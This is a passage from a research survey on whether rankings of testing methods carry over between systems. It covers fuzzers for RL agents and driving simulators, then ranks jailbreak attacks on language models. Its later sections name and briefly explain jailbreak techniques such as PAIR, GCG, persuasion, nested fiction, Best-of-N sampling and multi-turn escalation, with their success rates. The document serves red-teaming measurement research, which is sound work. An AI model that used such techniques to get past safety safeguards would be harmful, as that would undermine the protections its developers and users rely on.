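| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
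| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |

MDPFuzz ranked first in all three environments, so choosing it based on any one of them would have caused no selection regret in the other two. The rest of the order was similar in the two simpler environments, MountainCar and BipedalWalker, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Agreement with CARLA was lower, at 0.60 for MountainCar and 0.73 for BipedalWalker, mainly because random testing fell from second place to fourth in CARLA.

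MDPFuzz's lead is more certain in some environments than in others. On MountainCar it beat random testing by only 2%, which is within the variation between runs. On CARLA the standard deviation of its results was more than half the average, and its lead of 96 crashes over QDFuzz has a margin of error of more than 200. MDPFuzz came out ahead of every other method in Kang and colleagues' significance test, but the test produced only one result for all three environments combined.

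The evidence for a reversal between random testing and G-Model is stronger. Random testing found nearly five times as many crashes as G-Model on MountainCar, but G-Model found 31 more than random testing on CARLA, with a margin of error of about 22.

Random testing did well in the simpler environments only because it was fast. On MountainCar it ran 627,000 tests in 12 hours, compared with 446,000 for MDPFuzz and 86,000 for CureFuzz. Ranked by the share of tests that produced a crash, it drops from second place to fifth. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz overtakes MDPFuzz by the same measure. The order on CARLA is the same by either measure, because the simulator takes up nearly all the time and every method therefore ran between 1,900 and 2,400 tests.

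A team with a fast simulator therefore needs to know whether a published ranking gave the methods equal time or equal numbers of tests. Early stopping also affected the counts, because CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard starting situations aggressively and both ran out of them within four hours on MountainCar and eight hours on BipedalWalker.

Kang and colleagues chose the updated version of MDPFuzz because of Mazouni and Gotlieb's study, which rejected MDPFuzz's main feature, coverage guidance. They describe the updated version as lightweight and contrast it with fuzzers that spend time calculating coverage, so it appears to be the version without coverage guidance. If so, its success is consistent with the earlier study and is further evidence for the simpler fuzzer. Both studies also found that MDPFuzz beats random testing on BipedalWalker and CARLA. The fuzzers that lost to random testing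 in Kang and colleagues' 2026 study were newer ones that Mazouni and Gotlieb had not tested.

### Most crashes, most varied crashes and most useful crashes

A method that finds thousands of crashes may be finding the same problem repeatedly. Kang and colleagues therefore grouped the crashes by their starting conditions and, separately, by how the agent behaved. SeqDivFuzz, which they single out for diversity, led only on starting conditions, and only in the two simpler environments. Its crashes fell into an average of 2.8 groups on MountainCar, where no other method averaged more than 2.4, and 8.0 on BipedalWalker, where no other method averaged more than 2.0. CureFuzz led on CARLA with 12.0 groups to SeqDivFuzz's 10.0.

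The methods ranked quite differently on behaviour. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had 16.4 groups, random testing 15.8 and SeqDivFuzz only 2.0. On CARLA, G-Model led with 10.4, and MDPFuzz came last with 2.0 despite finding the most crashes. All six methods tied on MountainCar. Significance tests found no difference between the methods on starting conditions and placed SeqDivFuzz in the lower of two tiers on behaviour, so the evidence that it finds more varied crashes is weak.

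SeqDivFuzz appears more useful for repair. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent on each method's crashes, then ran all six methods against each repaired agent. SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, but only retraining on its crashes reduced the number found by every method, with reductions of 2% to 80%. Retraining on QDFuzz's crashes cut QDFuzz's own count by 42%, but MDPFuzz then found 31% more crashes than before. A team that wants crashes for retraining might therefore prefer SeqDivFuzz, although this evidence comes from one agent.

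### The simulator is part of the system under test

Whether a simulated car crashes depends on both the driving software and how the simulator models tyres, cameras and pedestrians. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested PeVi, a pedestrian-detection system, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The researchers built nearly identical scenes in both, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator they ran a genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, 40 times, which gave 400 scenarios. They counted a scenario as unsafe if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or narrowly missed them.

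The search worked about equally well in both simulators, finding 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator. Only 78 (34%) of the unsafe PreScan scenarios were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Of the rest, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45, and the car no longer came close enough for a near miss in 106. Of the 236 unsafe Pro-SiVIC scenarios, 212 (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. The only consistent finding about PeVi's failures was that it does badly when the car is travelling at 72 km/h or more.

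These results show that individual failures may not carry over to another simulator. Borg and colleagues used only one testing method, so their results can't show whether the ranking of methods would change. It would change only if some methods' failures carried over much less often than others', for instance because those methods had learned to exploit a quirk of PreScan.

Testing in several simulators is one way to avoid relying on such quirks. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) generated roads separately in two general-purpose simulators, ran each set in the other simulator, and reported a failure only where the two agreed. They compared the results with those from a digital twin, a detailed software replica of a particular vehicle, here a 1:16-scale electric car. The two simulators together predicted the digital twin's failures better than either did alone.

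Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, went further with MultiSim, which runs every road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which the simulators agree. They used three simulators (BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity) to test three lane-keeping systems. They counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in every simulator left out of the search, in all five repeats. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for the earlier two-simulator method and 47% for a search in one simulator.

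The comparison with a single simulator overstates MultiSim's advantage, because MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators before the check. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure. On DAVE-2, one of the three systems, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair of simulators.

Each pair of simulators amounts to a different testing method, and here the ranking did change with the system. BeamNG with Donkey was the best pair on DAVE-2, where 99% of its failures were valid, and on a second system, ViT, where 98% were. On the third, TCP, it was the worst pair, at 25%. BeamNG with Udacity had 55% valid failures on DAVE-2 but was the best pair on TCP, at 80%. Choosing the best pair on DAVE-2 would therefore have led to a selection regret of 55 points on TCP. The TCP figures come from six runs per pair, and the final check used a different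 simulator for each pair, which may explain part of the reversal.

### Two repeats of surrogate-assisted testing

Because simulations are slow, some methods use a surrogate, a faster model trained on the tests already run to predict where failures are likely. In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023) repeated two of their group's earlier studies of such methods.

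One of them had compared NSGA-II with NSGAII-DT, which uses decision trees to find the regions where serious failures cluster and then searches inside them. The original comparison used an automatic emergency brake. For the repeat, different members of the team tested a self-parking system in a scenario where a pedestrian stepped out from behind an obstacle. They kept the same simulator and allowed each method about as many simulations as before.

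| System | NSGAII-DT, failures | NSGA-II, failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake (original) | 731 | 411 | 1.8 |
| Automatic parking (repeat) | 1,733 | 639 | 2.7 |

The same method won on a different system, and by a larger margin. This is direct evidence of rank transfer, though for only one pair of methods. Two failures counted as different if they differed in any input value, which may overstate how many distinct failures a method finds when it repeatedly searches the same small regions. Nejati and colleagues themselves warn that tiny changes to a scenario can produce essentially the same failure.

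Other measures of the two searches were less consistent. In the original study, NSGAII-DT's solutions were spread much more evenly over the range of trade-offs between its goals, but this advantage disappeared in the repeat. Nejati and colleagues point out that the spread measure can be misleading when methods produce sets of different sizes, as these two do.

Their other repeat followed one tool, ARIsTEO, through three years of a competition in which tools look for inputs that make models of engineered systems break a stated requirement. The team used the same configuration each year. ARIsTEO's results were stable on most requirements but changed completely on a few. It broke one requirement about a line of cars in all 50 attempts in 2020 and in none in 2021 or 2022. In 2020 the team had reversed a subtraction, which made the requirement trivial to break, and had also run the simulation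 for too short a time. On a requirement for an engine's fuel control, ARIsTEO succeeded in all 50 attempts in both 2020 and 2021 but in none of ten in 2022, after the team corrected mistakes in the inputs. An error in how users entered the problem could therefore raise or lower a tool's standing in such a competition.

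## How the judge, the budget and the settings change an attack's rank

Two jailbreak attacks can change places on a language model that nobody has altered. An attack's success rate depends on the system under test, but also on how researchers judge the responses, how many attempts they allow and how they set up the attack. In symbols, it is

$$\text{ASR}(a, X;\, J, K, \theta)$$

for attack $a$ on system $X$, with judge $J$, up to $K$ attempts at each request and attack settings $\theta$. A test of rank transfer should change only $X$. Tables from different papers usually differ in the judge, the budget and the settings as well, so when they disagree about the best attack, the models may not be the reason.

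### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The third is the StrongREJECT-style judge, a language model (Qwen3-30B) that scores a refusal as zero and any other response by how specific and convincing it is. The table averages each attack's success rate over Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using the same 50 requests for each.

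| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (repeated rephrasing) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (an optimised suffix) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
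| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little training text, ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack, and 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase but don't answer the request.

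The classifier scored the translation attack 60 points higher than the model-based judge did, but it gave DeepInception a score of zero, so it is not simply more lenient. Part of the difference may come from how the team picked responses. When an attack produced several responses to one request, the classifier scored only the one that a separate scoring model had chosen, while the model-based judge scored them all and kept the highest score.

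### A new judge compared with a new model

Kendall's tau can show whether changing the judge alters the order of attacks more than changing the model does. The values below compare the order on two models under the same judge. They are calculated from the published success rates, with the correction for ties.

| Models compared | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
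| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 0.33 | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 and Qwen3 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna and Qwen3 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

For the same model, tau between the keyword-matching ranking and the model-based judge's ranking is 0.11 on Llama 2, 0.04 on Vicuna and −0.29 on Qwen3. On average, this change of judge disturbed the order more than a change of model did. The low values are hard to tell apart, since two unrelated orders of eight attacks have a tau of at least 0.14 about 36% of the time, but at least 0.57 only about 3% of the time.

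Selection regret shows a similar pattern. Under the model-based judge, using Llama 2's top attack on Vicuna gives a regret of 68 points. A team that tested on Vicuna itself but used keyword matching would have found translation and AutoDAN tied at 100%. Under the model-based judge, these score 6% and 64% on Vicuna, while PAP scores 100%, so the regret is 94 points if the team picks translation and 36 if it picks AutoDAN.

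The classifier produced the steadiest order across models, followed by keyword matching. Both judges put the translation attack first or second on every model. Keyword matching ranks it that high by mistake. It counts a translated request as a successful attack because the translation contains no refusal phrase, whichever model produces it. An order can therefore be repeatable, with a high tau between models, even if the judge is inaccurate.

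All these figures come from 50 requests per model and a single run of each attack, and the attacks' budgets ranged from one response per request to 25. Nobody has checked the model-based judge against human labels in this setting. The judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the prompts for PAP and guided PAIR's search, which could favour those attacks. The 68-point regret also depends on the judge, since the classifier gave PAP only 18% on Vicuna.

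### How a judge's errors reorder attacks

A judge can put attacks in the wrong order even if it is right equally often about each of them. Let $\alpha$ be the share of requests on which an attack truly succeeds. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, the reported rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

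Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed on half of the requests to each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The same arithmetic applies to two attacks on one system. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect, for instance, that attacks which add strings of nonsense characters produce more of the confused responses that common judges mistake for successes.

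The more attempts an attack gets, the more a judge's false positives inflate its measured success rate. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack that never succeeds but produces 50 responses to each request would still get a success rate of about 39.5%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. False positives disproportionately helped Best-of-N (BoN), an attack that repeatedly makes small random changes to a prompt, with up to 10,000 attempts per request in this case.

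People labelled only the responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so the judges' accuracy over all responses would be higher. The audit also multiplies each success rate by the share of apparent successes that people confirmed. This correction can only lower a rate, because it leaves out successes that the first judge missed.

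Judges may also disagree about which responses succeeded, not just how many. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same 12 million responses from one small model with two judges. The first counted 4.4% as successes and the second 0.3%. Only 0.12% counted as successes under both judges, so the first rejected more than half of the responses that the second, apparently stricter judge accepted. Sometimes the only safe choice is to leave an attack unranked, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) did with one attack after finding a limitation in its evaluator.

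### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p = 1\%$, this probability is about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 400, although each attempt is equally effective in both cases.

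The formula holds for a single request but gives the wrong answer when applied to an average over many requests. DeepInception scored 32% on Vicuna with one response per request. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, five responses would raise the rate to 85%. Nguyen and colleagues measured 66%, presumably because some requests are much harder than others and the attack keeps failing on them.

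This variation between requests can make attacks swap ranks as the budget grows. Suppose one attack always succeeds on 40% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, whatever the request. The first leads by 40% to 10% after one attempt, but the second leads by 65% to 40% after ten.

The first attack ranks higher again if an attack must succeed on every attempt, which is how *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts success. It still scores 40% after ten attempts, while the second scores almost zero. This stricter count would suit someone who needs test prompts that break the model every time, but someone worried about a persistent attacker would want to know whether any attempt succeeds.

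Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed such a crossing on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes simple random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM, a rival attack, with one attempt per request, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly as

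$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx c\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a parameter of that distribution rather than the true success rate. It is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. An attack with a larger $\alpha$ will eventually overtake one with a smaller $\alpha$. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. A team can therefore estimate how many attempts it would take for one attack to overtake another without running them all.

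### Which budget to hold equal

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave attacks the same number of calls to the model under test and recorded their success rates at every budget up to 100 calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 requests, TAP (which uses a second model to search a tree of prompts) led BoN by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100, BoN led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's 17-point early lead is well outside the margin of error of about 10 points, while BoN's 4.5-point later lead is just inside its margin of about 5. TAP clearly lost its advantage, but it is less clear that BoN is better at 100 calls.

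Nguyen and colleagues found a larger swing on Vicuna. In their main experiment, rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each and beat DeepInception's single response by 64% to 32%. When they limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. Both gaps are larger than sampling error over 50 requests would explain, but the team ran each version only once. The change also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, so the limit on responses may not be the only cause of the reversal.

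Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can differ in how many calls they make to a helper model. He et al. counted target calls because every such attack must make them, outsiders can count them, and providers restrict them. But an attack can reduce its target calls by first using a helper model to improve its prompts. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and embeds it in another task, needed few target calls but many helper calls, while PAIR needed many target calls and few helper calls. No attack driven by a helper model needed the fewest calls of both kinds.

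Letting every attack keep its own budget can also be reasonable. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) does so in its main benchmark, because a common limit may stop a method from working as its designers intended, and it reports the average number of tokens beside each success rate. This approach suits a benchmark meant to reproduce published results. A team with a fixed budget needs the success rate of each attack at the number of calls its budget allows, which it can read from a curve of success rate over all budgets.

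### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to measure. They illustrate the first condition with a clinical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better.

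Their main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation sampled eight responses per request under each of 49 generation settings and took the best of the 392, while GCG had one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The two rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is not evidence that Generation Exploitation is the better attack.

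Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each request under every setting to find out how much the settings themselves mattered. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The success rate for the best of 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random, because more requests moved from almost no chance of success to a small one. Most of the apparent benefit of varying the settings came from repeated sampling.

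Repeated sampling can match elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues put unaltered requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each and got a success rate of 83%. In an earlier study of 17 attacks with about as many attempts, the best attack scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result with their own 50 requests. Llama 2 refused all of them when asked once, but sampling 100 responses to each request gave a success rate of 50% under the model-based judge, and about 42% when a team member checked informally by hand. None of the eight attacks, which had smaller budgets, scored above 30% on Llama 2 under the model-based judge. An attack that gets many attempts should therefore have to beat the plain request repeated the same number of times.

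The second condition can fail because of the requests as well as the judge. The comparison of 17 attacks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Requests that models answer without an attack raise every attack's score and do little to separate good attacks from bad ones.

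Using the same requests, judge and budget for every attack removes only some of these problems. A shared judge can still make more mistakes on responses to one attack than on responses to another, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring its errors separately for each attack and each system.

### Choosing the attack's settings

Most attacks come with choices of their own, such as the wording of a template or the number of rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers usually report only one or a few of the possible settings. They ran PAIR with nine settings and bijection learning, which teaches the model a cipher and then uses it for the request, with 36. Both attacks faced the same 100 requests and the same judge. Maple and colleagues propose two measures to print beside the best score. The Variant Sensitivity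 Measure is

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}},$$

which is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one setting broke.

| Model and attack | Best setting | Mean of settings | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 69% | 39.7% | 0.42 | 88% |
| Mistral-7B, bijection learning | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
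| Qwen3-0.6B, PAIR | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, bijection learning | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |

If we rank the attacks by their best settings, bijection learning ranks first on Mistral and PAIR ranks first on Qwen3. If we rank them by their mean across settings, PAIR ranks first on both. Whether the order transfers between these two models therefore depends on how we summarise each attack's results.

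The mean has a weakness too, because it depends on which settings the researchers included. On Mistral, 30 of the 36 bijection learning settings scored 28% or less, and the other six averaged 66%. PAIR averaged 59% over its three settings with the most rounds. A tester who dropped the weak settings of both attacks after a first trial would again rank bijection learning ahead of PAIR on Mistral.

Defenders of best-case reporting argue that the highest score is the one that matters because it shows what an attacker can do. Maple and colleagues call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would keep the best score but argue that it is incomplete. Different settings succeed on different requests, so an attacker who tries several can succeed on more of them than the best setting alone. The best score also does not show whether an attack works under most settings or only after a long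 search.

The defence is reasonable when an attacker can try every setting on the target. It is weaker when a team can try only one setting on a new model, because the best setting for one model may not be the best for another. The bijection setting that scored 81% on Mistral scored 1% on Llama 3.1 8B, where another setting reached 17%. On Qwen3 it scored 37%, while the best setting scored 52%.

Union coverage gives bijection learning 36 attempts at each request and PAIR far fewer, so comparing the two attacks by this measure fails the test of conceptual coherence. Maple and colleagues also did not give the best single setting the same number of attempts, so some of the coverage gained over that setting may come from the extra attempts.

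Maple and colleagues ask researchers to report full results only for the settings they ran. This adds little work and doesn't require running every combination of settings, which nobody can do. Readers usually can't work out union coverage without these results, because papers that compare settings rarely record which requests each setting broke.

### The same attacks under their own rules and common rules

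Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, changed the judge and the budget together for five multi-turn attacks, which spread a harmful request over a conversation. They first ran each attack with its own judge and search rules, allowing up to 50 exchanges for each of 159 requests. They then limited all five attacks to ten exchanges, set the same retry limit for each, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table shows the success rates on two of the four models they tested.

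| Attack | GPT-4o, own rules | GPT-4o, common rules | GPT-5, own rules | GPT-5, common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Tau between the rankings under the two sets of rules is 0 on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B and −0.2 on GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B. The order changed much less between models, with tau ranging from 0.6 to 0.8 when every attack follows its own rules and from 0.6 to 1 under the common rules. A ranking from one of these models would therefore have been a fair guide to the order on another under the same rules, but different attacks come first under the two sets of rules. On GPT-4o, Chain of Attack ranks first when every attack follows its own rules,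 but it scores 23 points below the best attack under the common rules.

The judge and the budget affected each attack differently. On GPT-4o, requiring three judges to agree lowered Foot-in-the-Door's score by 69 points, while the smaller budget alone lowered it by less than 8. ActorBreaker's score fell by 34 points with the smaller budget and 21 with the three judges. Crescendo, which gradually steers a conversation away from harmless topics, changed by less than 10 points in either case.

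The common rules also affect the results. Requiring all three judges to agree discards any real success that one of them misses. An attack that stops as soon as its own lenient judge reports a success never looks for a response that would satisfy the others. A limit of ten exchanges rules out the long searches that ActorBreaker and X-Teaming rely on, so a team that expects patient attackers would also need to compare these methods at a larger budget.

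## Jailbreak attacks ranked across language models

Studies that run many attacks on many models, with the same requests and the same judge, give the clearest evidence on whether an attack's rank depends on the model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran an early one, *HarmBench*, after finding that earlier papers used at least nine different evaluation set-ups and that their comparisons rarely overlapped. They tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack.

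### HarmBench's grid

The models tested in HarmBench are old now, but Mazeika and colleagues published the success rates in full, so anyone can calculate how closely the ranking of attacks on one model matches the ranking on another. The table shows six of the 15 text attacks, and the plain request, on four models of about seven billion parameters. Each figure covers 400 requests. R2D2 is a model the team trained to resist GCG.

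| Attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 32.5% | 65.5% | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt (optimised suffix) | 15.3% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 0.5% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| TAP (tree search) | 9.3% | 51.0% | 66.5% | 60.8% |
| PAIR (iterative refinement) | 9.3% | 53.5% | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 2.7% | 18.9% | 32.9% | 24.3% |
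| Plain request | 0.8% | 24.3% | 65.8% | 14.2% |

AutoDAN was the best of the 15 attacks on Vicuna and the worst on Llama 2. A team that chose it from the Vicuna results would have succeeded on 0.5% of requests on Llama 2, where GCG, the best attack, succeeded on 32.5%. A team that chose GCG from the Llama 2 results would have come within half a percentage point of AutoDAN's success rate on Vicuna.

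The order held much better within a family of models. With the plain request counted as a sixteenth method, Kendall's tau is 0.75 between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, 0.77 between the 7B and 70B versions, and 0.82 between the two sizes of Vicuna. Between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, it is only 0.44. Success rates also varied little with size within a family but a lot between families, so Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

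Tau between the attack rankings on Llama 2 7B and Zephyr is −0.14, mainly because the attacks had hardly any meaningful ranking on Zephyr. Zephyr complied with 65.8% of requests sent unaltered, and ten of the 15 attacks did worse than that.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

*Jailbreak Foundry* covers newer attacks and some newer models. It uses AI agents to turn published papers into 30 working attacks, then runs them on ten models with one dataset (AdvBench) and one judge (GPT-4o). Each attack has the same settings on every model, so the attacks' unequal budgets can't explain why their ranking changes from one model to the next.

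The rewritten attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, though one was off by 20. Small differences between attacks may therefore be due more to the rewriting than to the attacks themselves. One complex attack scored 49 points lower when the agents worked from the paper without the original code.

The differences between models are far larger than that. On GPT-5.1, six attacks, including TAP and DeepInception, never succeeded, while the most effective succeeded 94% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks had a 0% success rate and only five reached 20%. But Mousetrap, which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it, succeeded 82% of the time.

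Among the attacks the study singles out, JailCon-CIT and EquaCode varied the most from model to model. JailCon-CIT, which mixes two tasks in one prompt, scored 94% on GPT-5.1, 100% on Qwen3-14B and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. EquaCode, which presents the request as equations and code, ranged from 2% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A team that chose JailCon-CIT because it was the best attack on GPT-5.1 would have had a selection regret of 82 points on GPT-OSS-120B.

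*Jailbreak Foundry* also compares classes of attack. Averaged over all ten models, attacks that revise their prompts using the target's responses were the strongest kind of search, with a success rate of 60.3%. On GPT-4 they had a higher success rate than attacks that sample many independent variants (71.5% versus 45.0%), but on GPT-5.1 the sampling attacks had the higher rate (50.9% versus 26.8%).

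JailCon accounts for the apparent reversal between the two broad classes of attack. Only five of the 30 attacks belong to the sampling class, and two of those are versions of JailCon, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use feedback.

A second reversal involves three attacks that disguise the request in a formal format, such as code or a database query. They averaged 66.0% across the ten models, the highest of any form of disguise, and 65.2% on GPT-5.1. On GPT-OSS-120B they averaged 2.1%, so none of the three can have scored much above 6%.

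### An order that held on two models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, provides some of the best evidence that rankings are stable. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with up to four families of attack, using 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it.

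| Family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The four attack families rank in the same order on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Static templates are clearly last, although the table slightly understates their success rate because it counts each of the six templates tried on a request as a separate attempt. Even if every success had been on a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

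Tree search (TAP) and iterative refinement (PAIR) may have changed places between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but their order is much less certain because PAIR's runs were incomplete. PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a software bug stopped it. In the four broad categories that PAIR appears to have completed on Fable 5, it had 158 successes and TAP had 121. On Opus 4.8, TAP led by about 8.7% to 7.7% when its results were weighted to match the mix of categories that PAIR covered.

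The order of PAIR and TAP also depends on the judge. The automatic scorer that guided the attacks on Opus 4.8 flagged a success on about 49% of PAIR's requests and 16% of TAP's, but the panel rejected most of PAIR's flagged successes.

On Fable 5.1, the gap between tree search and persuasion narrowed to 1.1 points, with tree search still ahead. With almost 8,000 requests for each family, that is a little more than chance would usually produce. The order reversed for criminal and economic requests, where persuasion succeeded 160 times and tree search 115. On the same requests, tree search had led 117 to 50 on Opus 4.8 and 30 to 5 on Fable 5.

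The model writing the attacks changed as well as the model under test. Franco used one uncensored model to attack Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer one to attack Fable 5.1. The model that scored responses during the tree search also changed.

Franco argues that a better attacker should help every family of attacks about equally, whereas persuasion's success rate rose 18-fold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and tree search's less than doubled. However, the quality of the writing may matter more for persuasion, which gets one try at each request, than for tree search, which can replace weak prompts. Franco has not run the newer attacker on Fable 5, which would settle the question.

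### Eight attackers on two sizes of Llama

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) reports an even more stable ranking of attacker models. The study tested for unfaithful answers, which contradict or add to a passage the model has just read, rather than harmful ones. Eight language models each wrote three questions about 500 passages, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 answered them. Three of the eight attackers also judged the answers by majority vote, and one of them, Llama 3.1 70B, was also a target.

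| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.27% | 13.00% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 7.47% | 6.67% |
| Qwen2-72B | 6.67% | 7.33% |
| C4ai-command | 5.60% | 5.40% |
| Qwen2-7B | 4.93% | 4.33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.20% | 2.93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.53% | 2.20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.47% | 1.67% |

Only Phi-3.5-MoE and Qwen2-72B changed places, giving a tau of 0.93, and their margins of error overlap on both models. The three types of question also ranked in the same order on both models. Questions with a false premise worked best, followed by simple questions meant to catch the model off guard, and then difficult ones.

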